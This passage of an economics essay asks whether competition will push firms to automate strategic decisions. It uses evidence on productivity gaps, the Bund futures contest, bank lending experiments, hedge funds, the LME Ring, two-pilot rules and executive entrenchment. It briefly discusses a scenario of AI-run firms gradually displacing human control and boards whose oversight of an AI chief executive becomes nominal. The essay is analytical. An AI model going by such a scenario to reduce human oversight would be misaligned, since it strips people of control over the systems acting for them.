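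The formula counts only displacement, but human-run firms can also convert to automation. Alchian thought imitation did for firms roughly what heredity does for animals. He expected firms to copy whatever successful companies seemed to have in common, especially when nobody could work out the best thing to do. Firms could then converge within only a few years, even if what they copied had little to do with the success.

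### Wide gaps between firms

Markets do not quickly remove firms that decide badly. If they did, the firms in any one industry would be about equally efficient, but their productivity varies widely. Syverson (2010), in *What Determines Productivity?*, reports that in a typical narrowly defined US manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity makes 1.92 times as much as a plant at the 10th percentile from the same measured inputs. In some industries the gap is considerably wider. In China and India, the average ratio is more than five to one.

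According to Syverson, economists have found in virtually every country, period and industry they have studied that more productive businesses are more likely to survive. However, this selection is evidently weak enough for plants with very different productivity to coexist.

Not all of the gap comes from bad decisions. Economists calculate productivity as the output that measured inputs can't explain, so it also reflects more skilled workers, newer machines with the same book value, and local markets where a plant can charge more. The plant with the lowest measured productivity could therefore have a sensible manager.

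Syverson also says that productivity differences persist, with a plant keeping roughly 60 to 80% of its lead or lag from one year to the next. That is too persistent to be pure chance, but if a lead kept shrinking at that rate, half of it would be gone within about one and a half to three years, and at most about a tenth would remain after ten. Measurement error probably makes leads look shorter-lived than they are. Even so, the growth table assumes that automated firms hold the same advantage for decades, which ordinary firms seldom seem to do. If automation gives a firm a lead that rivals can't buy or copy, market selection will have much longer to take effect.

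A firm's survival also depends on the price it can charge, not only on its efficiency. Suppose two bakeries have the same staff and ovens. One bakes 1,200 loaves a day and sells them for $2 each, taking in $2,400. The other bakes only 1,000 but can charge $2.60 because it is beside a railway station, so it takes in $2,600. The second bakery is less efficient but more likely to survive. Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2008), in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency*, studied industries where they could observe prices and physical quantities separately. They found that physically more efficient producers tended to charge less. Earlier studies had measured productivity by revenue, which mixes efficiency with demand, and had therefore understated how much each affects survival.

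A firm's profits depend on its patents, brand, location and past luck as well as its strategic decisions. A drug company with ten years left on a valuable patent can stay profitable with a board that takes six months to approve an acquisition, and it might still earn more than rivals that make better decisions.

### Badly managed firms that survive

Productivity figures measure decisions only indirectly. In *Measuring and Explaining Management Practices Across Firms and Countries*, Nicholas Bloom and John Van Reenen surveyed management practices at 732 medium-sized manufacturers in the United States, France, Germany and Britain. Better-managed firms were more productive and profitable, grew faster and were more likely to survive. Yet each country had a long tail of extremely badly managed firms.

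Bad management was more common where competition was weak and in family firms that handed control to the eldest son. Those family firms used birth order to make one of a firm's most important strategic decisions, the choice of chief executive, yet enough of them survived for the survey to pick up the pattern. The finding about competition gives some support to the argument that it will force firms to automate, because it suggests that firms that make bad decisions are less likely to survive in more competitive markets, though part of the effect may come from managers trying harder.

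According to PEDL (2017), a research programme on firms in poorer countries, the survey has since grown to more than 12,000 firms in 35 countries, and the link between management and survival still holds. PEDL also notes that India has a far longer tail of unproductive factories than the United States, which suggests that such factories survive more easily in India.

Economists can estimate how much this sorting matters by comparing two averages. Suppose three firms have management scores of 2, 3 and 4, and market shares of 20%, 30% and 50%. Their simple average score is 3, but the average weighted by size is 3.3 because the better firms are bigger. Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen (2015), in *Management as a Technology?*, used data on more than 10,000 firms in 30 countries and attributed about a fifth of the differences in management between countries to this effect. The United States had the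 highest size-weighted score. Markets there and elsewhere shift business towards better-managed firms, but most of the difference between countries has other causes.

None of these studies included a firm that had automated its strategy. They measured the effects of ordinary differences between firms run by people, which may be small compared with the differences advanced AI could create. A company that produces half as much as its rival from the same inputs can evidently survive, at least for a while, but these studies don't show whether it could survive against a rival that produced ten times as much.

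### The battle of the Bund

A market can also move from one firm to another within months. The best-known case involves futures on the Bund, the German government's long-term bond. A futures contract lets traders agree today on a price for buying or selling the bond later. LIFFE, a London exchange, launched a Bund contract in 1988, and its traders shouted their orders to each other on a trading floor. In 1990 a new Frankfurt exchange, DTB, began to offer an almost identical contract, which its members traded by computer.

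*Competition between Exchanges* (Cantillon and Yin, 2008) describes how DTB, the newcomer, competed with London's LIFFE for Bund trading. Leading German banks agreed in 1991 to support trading on DTB, which raised its market share to nearly 20% by July of that year. From 1992 to 1996, its share stayed at about 30%. DTB then became easier to reach from abroad, because US regulators gave American traders access and a European directive let firms elsewhere in the EU join without opening a German office. In 1997 DTB extended its hours to match LIFFE's, and that September both exchanges stopped charging fees on Bund trades. By the end of the year their market shares were equal, and by mid-July 1998 LIFFE had clearly lost.

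If DTB had 95% of the market by then, the growth gap in those last months was equivalent to more than 500 percentage points a year. Liquidity, the ability to buy or sell quickly without moving the price, produced that gap, which was too large for any difference in ordinary efficiency to explain. Traders want to be where the other traders are, so each trader who switches exchanges makes the old exchange less attractive and the new one more so.

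Suppose that trading a contract on an exchange costs the fee plus 10 times the share of trading done elsewhere, and that the old exchange costs an extra 4 per contract. If the new exchange has a share x of the market, its traders pay 10(1 − x) on top of the fee, and traders on the old exchange pay 10x + 4. The new exchange is cheaper only if x is above 30%. Below that share, traders return to the old exchange. Above it, each trader who switches makes the new exchange cheaper for the others, until everyone has moved. If the old exchange's extra cost rises from 4 to 5, the tipping point falls to 25%, and a new exchange with 30% of the market goes on to take all of it.

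Real traders were less uniform, which helps to explain how DTB could hold about 30% for so long. Cantillon and Yin estimate that the traders who cared most about liquidity would have needed about twice the discount that the least demanding traders needed to make up for DTB's thinner market at the start. DTB also won its position mainly by attracting firms that had belonged to neither exchange, not by persuading LIFFE's members to switch. How much each factor mattered is still uncertain. *How and When Do Markets Tip?* (Cantillon and Yin, 2007), an earlier draft, gave most of the credit to easier access from abroad and treated liquidity as secondary. The 2008 version that replaced it found that easier access had only a marginal effect on membership.

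In this case a more automated firm quickly beat a less automated one, but the automation replaced floor traders. A trade on the London floor needed one broker to talk to the client and another to stand in the pit, while a trade on DTB needed only the first. People still decided whether to buy Bund futures, and executives at both exchanges still set the fees, chose the products and fought the price war. LIFFE survived by copying DTB. It moved its Bund trading onto computers in August 1998 and soon became fully electronic.

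The case was also unusual. Cantillon and Yin wrote in 2008 that no exchange had repeated such a complete victory and that most attempts had failed. In *Competition between exchanges* (2011), they noted that trading in a single security is often split between several venues, and some exchanges kept their trading floors for many years.

Automated strategy would spread in this way only if each firm that adopted it made it more valuable to other firms. This happens in Critch's story, where automated companies prefer to trade with one another. But while few companies are automated, competition discourages automation, because an automated firm still has to wait for other firms' lawyers. Such an economy could look stable for years and then change very fast, but nobody has shown that automated firms would refuse slower partners who offered them a better price.

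### Could automated firms be copied?

Selection among firms may be weak because a successful firm can't reproduce. The essayist Gwern Branwen argues that no outstanding corporation has cloned itself and taken over every industry because corporations consist of people, who can't be copied. A company that opens a second division has to hire different staff, who may not pick up the first division's habits. The company itself may also change as its founders retire.

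A firm's advantage shrinks quickly if its new divisions copy it poorly. Suppose a firm is 30% more efficient than average, and each new division keeps only half the lead of the division that set it up. After three steps, the lead is less than 4%. If each division kept 98%, the lead would still be more than 28%.

Dwarkesh Patel argues in *What fully automated firms will look like* that AI would remove this limit. A firm made of software could copy its best engineer a million times, or copy a whole team that had worked well together, with its skills and unwritten knowledge. It could replace every middle manager with a copy of its chief executive. Whatever made one firm successful could then spread intact, and selection among firms would start to work as it does among living things, but much faster. Patel gives this picture a 25% chance of being roughly right. He developed it with Ege Erdil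 and Tamay Besiroglu, who also helped write the Mechanize essay discussed earlier, so the two essays are not independent.

Copying would also undermine Dutta and Radner's theorem, which relies on decreasing returns. A firm that can duplicate everything that makes it profitable doesn't face decreasing returns, so it has less reason to stop growing at a fixed level of capital.

Markets can eliminate firms that decide less well only if more successful firms can copy the source of their own success as they grow. Andon Labs could install Luna, the AI manager of its San Francisco shop, in a hundred more shops by tomorrow, but each shop would need a lease, stock, permits and customers. Judging by Luna's record so far, each would also lose money. Copying will matter most in businesses that consist almost entirely of software and much less in those that need mines, shops or drug licences.

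Markets eliminate weaker firms only if those firms also can't copy what makes their rivals better. If every firm can rent the same AI managers, they all improve together and none gains an advantage that could drive the others out. The industry might still converge on automated decisions, but firms would get there by buying AI systems, and few would need to go bankrupt. Patel expects a firm's remaining protection to be its intellectual property and its data. In his example, General Motors could hire or copy engineers as good as Tesla's, but it couldn't get Tesla's self-driving model, or the millions of hours of driving data behind it, without stealing them.

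Copying a successful firm is useful only if its success came from skill rather than luck. Suppose a thousand automated firms each make five acquisitions, and each acquisition has an even chance of succeeding. About 31 firms will succeed every time by chance, and an investor who copied all 31 would be copying average firms. Telling skill from luck would take years, however fast the software runs, because firms make few acquisitions. Patel accepts that a firm's internal planning has to be checked against profits and losses in the market, and that a very large firm risks drifting away from market demand.

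Finally, copying has to favour firms without human strategists. A human board can approve a way of running warehouses once, and software can then copy it to a thousand sites, so the approval hardly slows the copying. People would hold the firm back only if each copy needed its own strategic decisions, or if the software's strategy were so much better that any human change made it worse. Patel imagines Google spending $100 billion a year on computing for an AI chief executive that tests thousands of possible strategies. A human board could still vote on the strategy that tested best, but it might understand so little of the analysis that its oversight would be nominal.

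Established companies would probably be slow to reorganise in this way. Gwern argues in his *‘tech economics’ directory* that existing firms are built around people and have to redesign themselves completely before they can benefit much from automation. Change may therefore build up for years and then arrive suddenly in a crisis. In the meantime, the fully automated firms would mostly be start-ups, which begin with far less than 1% of a market. Starting from 0.01%, they would need about 31 years to reach half the market if they grew 30 percentage points a year faster than their rivals, and about 9 years if they grew 100 points faster. To sustain the faster rate, they would have to add capital, equipment and customers almost as easily as they copy software.

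## Firms and industries that kept people in charge

Some firms still pay people to make decisions that software could make for less. Whether their survival counts against the argument that competition pushes firms to automate depends on why they kept those people. A bank whose loan officers make better lending decisions than a model is at little risk from rivals that use the model. Where the law requires a second pilot, airlines have never had to compete with an airline that flies with only one. Customers may also pay extra to deal with a person, owners may accept a lower profit, or a firm may face so little competition that it can afford the extra cost.

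### Handelsbanken's branches

Svenska Handelsbanken, one of Sweden's largest banks, has left much of its lending to its branches since the early 1970s. Jan Wallander, who became chief executive in 1970 after a crisis at the bank, abolished central budgets and made branch managers responsible for their own customers and results. The Independent describes its approach as traditional face-to-face banking, in which branch managers can make lending decisions. At many other banks, head office sets the lending rules and a scoring model applies them.

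Handelsbanken aims to be more profitable than the average of its competitors, mainly by having more satisfied customers and lower costs, and says its loan losses have been lower than theirs since the early 1990s. In 2020, the first year of the pandemic, bad loans cost it 0.03% of its lending. The average was 0.36% at its Nordic peers and 0.70% at large European banks, according to S&P Global Market Intelligence.

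On a loan of 2 million kronor, a gap of 33 basis points is 6,600 kronor a year, which would pay for several hours of a branch manager's time. But the managers' judgement probably explains only part of the gap. The bank's finance chief also credited the large amount of collateral behind its loans. A bank that lends mainly against property will usually lose less than one that lends to oil companies, whoever approves the loans. The loss rate also leaves out any income the bank missed because a branch turned away good borrowers.

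For a long time, Handelsbanken's branches didn't seem to make the bank expensive to run. Its head of investor relations told The Independent that it had the lowest expense ratio of the main Nordic banks. By late 2018, investors had begun to doubt the model. Euromoney reported that the bank's shares had fallen about 7% between summer and autumn, while those of its rivals SEB and Swedbank rose 11% and 6%. Eleven analysts recommended selling Handelsbanken and three recommended buying it. Its return on equity (profit as a share of the owners' capital) then fell from 11.9% to 10.0% in 2020. That September, the bank announced that it would close nearly half of its roughly 380 Swedish branches and spend more on digital services.

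In 2021 Handelsbanken's expenses fell from 51.8% of its income to 45.8%. Branch closures explain less of this drop than they appear to, because income rose by 7%. Adjusted for profit-sharing, one-off items and exchange rates, expenses rose by 3%, because the bank spent 718 million kronor more on development. Credit losses were close to zero that year, and in 2024 the bank reported a slightly negative loss ratio, meaning it released more from its reserves for bad loans than it added. Closing branches has therefore not visibly increased bad loans. Either managers judge borrowers just as well from fewer offices, or the large number of branches was not the reason for the low losses.

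In 2024 the bank earned a return on equity of 14.6%, less than SEB or Swedbank. Its way of working may now be lowering shareholders' returns, but they haven't agreed to accept less, since the bank's stated goal is still to beat its competitors.

### What loan officers add to a model

Handelsbanken chose its customers as well as its way of deciding, so its record can't show how much its managers' judgement contributed. Experiments can better isolate the effect of human judgement. *Rise of the Machines* reports a randomised experiment on car loans that compared an algorithm with human underwriters, the staff who approve or refuse applications. The algorithm's loans earned 10.2% more profit, and their default rate was 6.8% lower. The underwriters did about as well as the algorithm on simple, low-risk loans but worse on the risky and complicated ones, where a defender of human judgement would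 expect them to do best. The gap was also wider near approval thresholds where the underwriters' interests were more likely to conflict with the lender's.

A lender can also use a model and let its staff adjust the result. Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, tested this with 428 suppliers that sell on credit. A company called Credit2B gives these suppliers a credit score and a recommended credit limit for each customer, based on a neural network trained to predict late payment. In December 2018, a randomly chosen half of the suppliers received a slider for raising or lowering the recommended limit. The others saw only the recommendation, though many could already depart from it to some extent.

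Over the next two months, payment defaults fell 13% more among the suppliers with the slider than among the others. The slider group's total lending didn't change noticeably compared with the other group's, so these suppliers had not simply become stricter. They made many small cuts and a few large increases, and they moved credit towards customers with lower scores. This shift suggests that they had found good customers whom the model undervalued.

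Nearly all of the improvement came from private companies that had no account on Facebook, Twitter or LinkedIn. The slider did not improve the suppliers' results for companies listed on a stock exchange or active on social media. A salesperson may know that a small workshop has just won a large order, while the model has almost no data on it. The salesperson's advantage will probably shrink as more information about small firms goes online.

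The slider made payment worse among customers that bought on credit from many suppliers. But total orders increased 68% more for suppliers that had the slider, so some may have knowingly taken more risk to win sales. The model was trained only to predict late payment, while the people using it also cared about revenue, so a test that scores both on late payment will undervalue the people.

Two months is too short to show whether the riskier customers defaulted later. Costello and colleagues didn't register their subgroups in advance, and Costello sits on Credit2B's advisory board.

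A lender in the Chinese province of Zhejiang, which makes small-business loans of several hundred thousand yuan, removed people from its decisions and later brought them back. Loan officers decided alone from 2016 to 2020, and an AI model decided alone from 2021 to mid-2023, according to the slides *The value of Man in AI and Man*. Since then, loan officers have made the decisions after seeing the model's recommendation. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, found that the officers added more profit when a decision used more "soft" information, such as an impression of the owner's character, which is hard to store in a database. They added less when their own interests conflicted with the company's. This is only one company, but it brought people back in a market where many lenders were adopting the same technology.

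Loan officers may also need encouragement to disagree with a model. *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (ASU News, 2026) describes a field experiment by Tian Lu of Arizona State University in which loan officers made fairer and more accurate decisions when encouraged to question the AI's recommendations.

Together these studies suggest that Handelsbanken's managers are most useful with small local firms that leave few records, and least useful with standard loans such as mortgages, where a model has plenty of data.

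### Fund managers who make their own decisions

Hedge funds allow an industry-wide comparison of human and automated decision-making. In a discretionary fund, people make the daily investment decisions, while in a systematic fund, a computer follows rules written by people, with little or no daily human involvement. Harvey, Rattray and colleagues (2017), in *Man vs. Machine*, compared more than 9,000 funds between 1996 and 2014. They classified each fund by searching its description for words such as "algorithm" and "statistical", and separated equity funds, which trade shares, from macro funds, which typically bet on currencies, interest rates and whole markets.

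| | Return per year | Volatility | Return divided by volatility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macro, systematic | 4.9% | 10.9% | 0.45 |
| Macro, discretionary | 1.6% | 5.1% | 0.31 |
| Equity, systematic | 1.1% | 3.2% | 0.34 |
| Equity, discretionary | 1.2% | 4.8% | 0.25 |

Volatility measures how much a return varies from year to year. The table shows returns after subtracting short-term interest, whatever an investor could have earned from well-known strategies, and fees, which cover the cost of paying the managers.

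The systematic funds did slightly better for the risk they took, but Harvey and colleagues describe the results as similar, and the difference could easily be luck. Over 18.5 years, chance typically moves the ratio in the last column by about 0.23. If the two groups' returns were unrelated, it would take more than 400 years of data to show that a gap of 0.14 was real.

Investors nevertheless preferred funds in which people made the decisions. At the end of 2014, systematic funds made up 31% of the funds but managed only 26% of the money, so the average systematic fund was about a fifth smaller than the average discretionary one. Harvey and colleagues link this to distrust of algorithms, and say some of the world's largest hedge fund investors partly or entirely avoid systematic funds. If they are right, customers kept people in charge without getting better results. But all four authors had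 worked for or advised Man Group, which sells systematic funds, so they had a commercial reason to call the distrust unjustified.

The figures end in 2014, before the recent advances in AI, and the two kinds of fund may no longer be evenly matched. Among funds for ordinary savers, automation has already overtaken human judgement, with US index funds holding slightly more money by the end of 2023 than funds whose managers choose investments. Index funds gained this share largely because they charge much less, but it still took them 47 years from Vanguard's launch of the first index fund for the general public.

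### The London Metal Exchange's Ring

Dealers at the London Metal Exchange still set some of the world's metal prices by shouting and making hand signals across a circle of seats called the Ring. They trade each metal in five-minute sessions. The exchange suspended the Ring in March 2020 because of the pandemic and set its prices electronically instead. In January 2021 it proposed closing the Ring permanently.

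LME's *Outcomes of Discussion Paper on Market Structure* (2021) reported 192 responses and concluded that electronic pricing was more transparent, easier to take part in and more reliable. The exchange reopened the Ring anyway, because many of the smaller companies that produce or use metal preferred it. Under a compromise LME settled on later that year, dealers in the Ring set the Official Prices, which these companies use in their contracts, and the electronic market sets the closing prices, which matter more to financial firms and larger metal companies.

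The compromise saved only a small part of the old business. After the reopening, volumes were about 90% lower than before the pandemic, according to *LME's metal trading hit lowest since 2010 despite record prices*. About 30 firms dealt in the Ring in the 1980s, but only seven remained by August 2024, after the French bank Société Générale decided to leave (Reuters, *LME open-outcry trade lives on*, 2024). One industry source estimated that keeping traders on the floor as well as in the office can cost a firm $1 million a year. The LME has said it will close the floor if fewer than six firms take part, which would happen if two more left. In July 2026, its price list still included fees for Ring trades (LME, 2026).

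Metal companies value the Ring because they think its prices are free of speculation by funds and algorithms. They may be wrong, since one industry source told Reuters that the exchange had compiled the same prices electronically during the pandemic and "no one noticed any difference". But dealers can profit from offering what customers want even if those customers are mistaken, and an executive at one of the remaining dealers said the firm was still making money from the Ring.

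The LME was also well protected from competitors. Its *Annual report and financial statements* (2026) describes the use of its Official Prices in supply contracts around the world as a key competitive advantage. If a mine and a smelter have agreed to trade copper at the LME price for ten years, neither can switch to another exchange's price without renegotiating. The London futures exchange that lost its trading in German bonds within months had no such protection, because its customers could buy an almost identical contract in Frankfurt. The LME's trading volume grew by 8% in 2025 and it made an after-tax profit of $94 million, so keeping the Ring has at least not driven its customers away.

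The LME is steering customers towards electronic trading where they haven't objected as strongly. In March 2026 it raised fees by about 20% for many of the client trades that dealers arrange between their offices, and cut fees for clients' electronic trades by around 8% (LME, 2025). Jakubowski (2026) reports in *LME cuts electronic trading fees but raises inter-office charges for 2027* that the exchange will raise most inter-office fees by almost 20% again in January 2027.

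The New York Stock Exchange has also kept a trading floor, although computers match nearly all of its trades. As in London, people still help set the day's most important prices. Firms called designated market makers oversee the auctions that open and close trading in each share, and their floor staff can step in when buyers and sellers are badly out of balance. The floor closed for two months in the spring of 2020, and the exchange ran electronically.

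### Two pilots in the cockpit

European rules require two pilots on commercial flights in any jet and in any aircraft with more than nine passenger seats. Aircraft manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other sleeps, which might later lead to airliners with a single pilot. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned Dutch and German aerospace research centres to find out whether this would be as safe as the current arrangement.

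Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *D-9 Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, drew on interviews, a survey and two simulator experiments. They concluded that nobody can currently demonstrate that flying with one pilot at the controls is as safe as flying with two. One reason is that a pilot may fall ill. A colleague in the next seat notices this after about 90 seconds on average, and can see sweating or a change in skin colour, or ask a question. Sensors that track a pilot's eyes or heart rate are not yet as reliable, especially when the pilot is only partly incapacitated.

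The sleeping pilot is also a poor substitute for one who is awake. People can think less clearly for up to 35 minutes after waking. If the cabin suddenly loses pressure at 35,000 feet, a pilot typically has 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness to put on an oxygen mask, and the sleeping pilot first has to wake up and understand what is happening.

The second pilot matters most as a check on the first. In one simulated flight, a pilot flying alone chose the wrong airport for a diversion, and the crew corrected the mistake only after the other pilot returned and they reviewed the decision together. Software can check some predictable tasks, but Rutten and colleagues found no technology or procedure that could replace the second pilot's checks in general. Because the second pilot checks the other pilot as well as the autopilot, better automation doesn't remove the need for one unless the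 software can also catch the remaining pilot's mistakes.

These findings don't show that flying with one pilot awake is more dangerous. The manufacturers hadn't given the researchers details of the systems that would support the lone pilot. In one of the experiments, which had few participants, crews handled an engine fire equally well whether or not one pilot had just been woken. The rule places the burden of proof on whoever wants to remove a pilot, and proof is hard to get because accidents are so rare. If two-pilot airliners had one fatal accident in every five million flights, it would take about 15 million flights without a fatal accident to be 95% confident that a new arrangement was at least as safe.

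The rule also removes the competitive pressure to drop the second pilot. Suppose a second pilot costs an airline $200 an hour and an aircraft carries 160 passengers on a two-hour flight. The second pilot then adds $2.50 to the cost of each ticket. Without the rule, an airline might drop the second pilot to undercut its rivals, and they might feel obliged to follow. While the rule applies to all of them, none loses business by keeping the second pilot.

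Rutten and colleagues expect airlines to gain little even if EASA allows one pilot to sleep. Manufacturers hope that long flights could carry fewer pilots, but this would save money only if EASA also let pilots work longer shifts, and the researchers found no sign that it would. Airlines would also have to pay for new equipment and training. Flying the whole way with one pilot would save more, but AIN's *EASA pauses its single pilot operations research* (2025) reports that EASA needs further research and new technology before it can recommend that. The agency had already moved its target for deciding on smaller crews from 2027 to 2030, according to Mexico Business News' *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*.

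### What kept people in place

The four industries kept people for different reasons, and some of those reasons are more likely than others to withstand better software.

| Case | What people cost | What mainly kept them | What could remove them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handelsbanken's branch lending | Offices and staff | Low losses and satisfied customers | Better data on small local firms |
| Discretionary hedge funds | Managers' pay | Investors' preference | Cheaper funds with a clearly better record |
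| The LME's Ring | About $1 million a year per dealer | Metal companies' preference and weak competition | Two more dealers leaving |
| The two-pilot cockpit | A second salary on each flight | A rule that applies to every airline | Proof that fewer pilots are as safe |

The strongest evidence that people decide better than models comes from lending to small, obscure firms, but those lenders also had a model's advice. Their advantage shrinks as models improve, which weakens the case for keeping people in charge. The investors and metal companies who prefer people may keep choosing them for longer, because they did so even with little evidence of better results. But that preference costs them little, and they may give it up if automated decisions become much cheaper, as some investors did when they moved from actively managed funds to index funds.

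The pilots' protection is the only one in the table that doesn't depend on what a customer or owner wants, but it can still change. According to FLYER, the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, says progress toward single-pilot airliners has stalled for the time being.

None of the four cases clearly shows owners giving up profit to keep people in charge. The London Metal Exchange comes closest, since it kept its trading floor, the Ring, after concluding that electronic pricing was better. However, the dealers pay to staff the Ring, and the exchange benefits from keeping the metal companies loyal.

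### The firms that disappeared

These cases are all survivors, so they may make human control look better than it was. People write about Handelsbanken because it did well, and a bank that trusted its branch managers and failed would attract much less attention.

Suppose 100 banks let people approve loans and earn 8% a year on average, while 100 others use software and earn 10%. Within each group, returns are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, and any bank that earns less than 8% closes. About 50 of the human-run banks survive, with an average return of 11.2%, and about 69 of the automated ones survive, with an average of 12.0%, so the gap shrinks from 2 points to 0.8. If the human-run banks varied more, with a standard deviation of 6 points, their survivors would average 12.8% and look better than the automated banks. This could easily happen, since a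 bank that depends on its managers' judgement will do very well with good managers and very badly with poor ones.

The hedge fund comparison is least affected by this problem. Harvey and colleagues included funds that had closed and excluded results from before each fund joined the database, since funds are more likely to join after a good run.

In the other cases, the closest thing to a list of failures is the two dozen or so dealers that have left the Ring since the 1980s, and many of them probably closed or sold only their Ring business. Each departure also helps the remaining dealers, who can take over the departing firm's customers. If all the dealers together earn $10 million a year from the Ring and each spends $1 million on it, 30 dealers would lose money, ten would break even, and seven would make a profit of about $430,000 each. The remaining dealers can therefore truthfully say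 that the Ring is profitable, although it stopped being profitable for most of the firms that once traded there.

LaBranche was once among the largest firms whose staff managed trading in particular shares on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange. The exchange moved most of its trading to computers in the mid-2000s, and in 2010 LaBranche sold that business to the British bank Barclays for $25 million. LaBranche had little choice about automation, because the exchange changed the system its business depended on.

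Failures of human judgement are also easy to overlook because human judgement is the norm. Barings, a British bank founded in 1762, collapsed in 1995 after a trader in Singapore had hidden losses that reached £827 million. Few people would say Barings failed because it kept people in charge, since every bank did so at the time. When Knight Capital and Zillow lost hundreds of millions of dollars, however, accounts of the losses included the software from the start. Comparisons will therefore tend to include too many automated firms among well-known failures and too many that relied on people among admired survivors.

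### From single loans to strategy

Most of these cases concern operational decisions about a single loan, trade or flight. People made the strategic decisions throughout. Handelsbanken's executives decided to leave lending to the branches and later to close nearly half of them, and the LME's executives decided to keep the Ring. No firm in these cases competed with a rival whose software chose its strategy, so their survival can't show that human strategists would compete successfully against automated ones.

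Cost is one part of the comparison that applies to corporate strategy, and it favours keeping human strategists, because a board reviews far fewer decisions than a loan officer does. If Ring dealers can afford to keep traders on the floor every working day, a large company can afford to have its directors read a proposal.

It is harder to say whether the directors' judgement would be useful. Loan officers helped most where data were scarce, as they nearly always are for strategic decisions. But a loan officer has met the borrower and soon learns whether the loan went bad. A director asked to approve the purchase of a foreign company may never have visited it, and may retire before it is clear whether the purchase was a good idea.

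Customers are also less likely to object if a firm replaces its human strategists, because few know or care who approved their supplier's last merger. By contrast, a metal company uses the LME's Official Price every day and can complain if the exchange changes how it sets that price.

Of all investment decisions, those made by discretionary macro funds most resemble corporate strategy, because a manager can stake much of a fund's capital on a single view about interest rates. People did about as well as software in macro investing, at least until 2014. But a fund can usually sell its position within days if the manager is wrong, while a company that has bought a rival or built a factory may have to live with the decision for decades.

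## What managers, boards and shareholders want

The third premise of the argument from competition is that owners and managers will not or cannot hold back from automating decisions. Managers, at least, look well placed to hold back. In most companies, the executives who now set the strategy would also decide whether software should set it instead, and few people choose to eliminate their own jobs. Only the board can overrule them, and it gets most of its information about the company from them.

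### The private benefits of control

Economists use the term "private benefits of control" for what a person gains from running a company and doesn't share with the other owners. These include generous pay, status, the company jet and the power to pursue pet projects. An executive who owned the whole company would pay for them out of her own pocket, but most executives own very little. *Enjoying the Quiet Life?* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2003) cites a sample of large American companies in which 90% of chief executives owned less than 5% of the shares.

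Suppose that replacing a chief executive with software would raise a company's value by $500 million, but she would lose pay and status worth $60 million to her. If she owns 1% of the shares, she gains only $5 million on them, so she has good reason to argue against the change. She would need to own more than 12% to favour it. The shareholders could pay her $60 million to leave and still be $440 million better off, but they would first need to know how much value the software would add, and they would normally ask her for that estimate.

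Self-interest may also lead executives to automate the jobs below them before their own. Amazon's executives automated lower-level jobs first, but this is weak evidence of their motives, because ordering stock is much easier to automate than setting strategy.

Most of an executive's private benefits come with the post, regardless of who makes the decisions. A chief executive who approves whatever the software recommends keeps her salary and perks, and can work fewer hours. Self-interest therefore leads executives to defend their formal authority much more than their real authority. They have a reason to oppose a company without executives, but little reason to oppose one in which they oversee the software in name only.

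### Managers who are hard to remove

Bertrand and Mullainathan tried to find out what managers want by studying what they do when they are harder to remove. In the 1980s, a corporate raider could buy a company against its managers' wishes, often with borrowed money repaid by selling some of the company's assets. Between 1985 and 1991, 30 American states passed laws that blocked such asset sales and mergers for three to five years unless the board had agreed beforehand. Executives helped shape some of these laws, including Arizona's, which people called the "Greyhound Bill" because executives of the bus company Greyhound had practically written it.

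Each law covered companies incorporated in the state that passed it, wherever their factories were. Bertrand and Mullainathan could compare two factories in New York, one belonging to a Delaware corporation and the other to a California corporation, before and after Delaware passed its law in 1988. Both factories faced the same local economy, but only the Delaware corporation's managers were newly protected.

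After the laws passed, white-collar wages at the protected companies' factories rose by about 4% and production workers' wages by about 1%. The companies closed fewer old factories but also opened fewer new ones, so they grew no faster. Productivity and the return on capital both fell. Bertrand and Mullainathan concluded that protected managers may prefer a "quiet life" to running a bigger company. They avoid difficult decisions, such as closing a factory, and may use higher wages to avoid conflict with their staff.

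A manager who wants a quiet life would probably be slow to replace his colleagues with software. He might be less reluctant to automate his own decisions, because he could then avoid making difficult ones, such as which factory to close.

### Can competition replace shareholders' control?

In *Does Corporate Governance Matter in Competitive Industries?*, Giroud and Mueller (2009) used the same laws to test whether competition keeps managers in line when the threat of takeover weakens. They studied 10,960 companies from 1976 to 1995 and measured competition by summing the squares of firms' market shares in each industry. A monopoly scores 1, and an industry of ten equal firms scores 0.1.

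On average, the laws lowered companies' return on assets by 0.6 percentage points, from a typical level of about 7.4%. It fell by 1.5 points in the least competitive fifth of industries and by only 0.1 points in the most competitive fifth. Wages, input costs and overheads rose only where competition was weak. When news of the laws first broke, share prices fell in less competitive industries but barely moved in competitive ones.

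If these results are right, they support the third premise. Executives in a competitive industry can't keep themselves in charge at the company's expense for long, even if no shareholder can remove them. Executives whose company has few rivals have much more freedom to do so.

However, Karpoff and Wittry (2018), in *Institutional and Legal Context in Natural Experiments*, pointed out that the effect of these laws depended on court rulings, other laws and the defences a company already had. When they accounted for these, the conclusions of nine earlier studies changed substantially. For example, the estimated fall in return on assets shrank from 1.7 points to 0.8, which was too small to distinguish from chance.

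*The Dubious Impact of State Antitakeover Provisions* (Baker, 2025) found "scant evidence" that the laws had any consistent effect. The usual method compares newly covered companies partly with companies that an earlier law already covered, which distorts the result if a law's effects build up over time. The laws could also be expected to have little effect because boards could already use a "poison pill", which makes a takeover extremely expensive by letting the other shareholders buy new shares cheaply once a raider's stake passes a set level. A board can adopt one at short notice, so managers had this protection with or without the new laws.

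Bloom and Van Reenen's management survey also supports the idea that competition disciplines managers. They found more bad management where competition was weak, though a survey can't establish cause and effect as clearly as these studies can.

### Profit or welfare

Even a perfectly obedient manager has to know what the shareholders want. Milton Friedman argued in 1970 that they generally want as much money as possible, within the law and ethical custom. Hart and Zingales (2017), in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, agree that managers should serve shareholders but think Friedman's view of what shareholders want is too narrow. People who pay extra for free-range chicken or an electric car may want the companies they own to make similar choices.

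Friedman argued that a company should make money and let its shareholders spend it on good causes. Hart and Zingales accept this for charity, since a shareholder can donate as easily as a company can. But the argument fails when shareholders can't undo the harm a company causes. If a company lets software launch a dangerous product unchecked, shareholders can't use their dividends to reverse the injuries.

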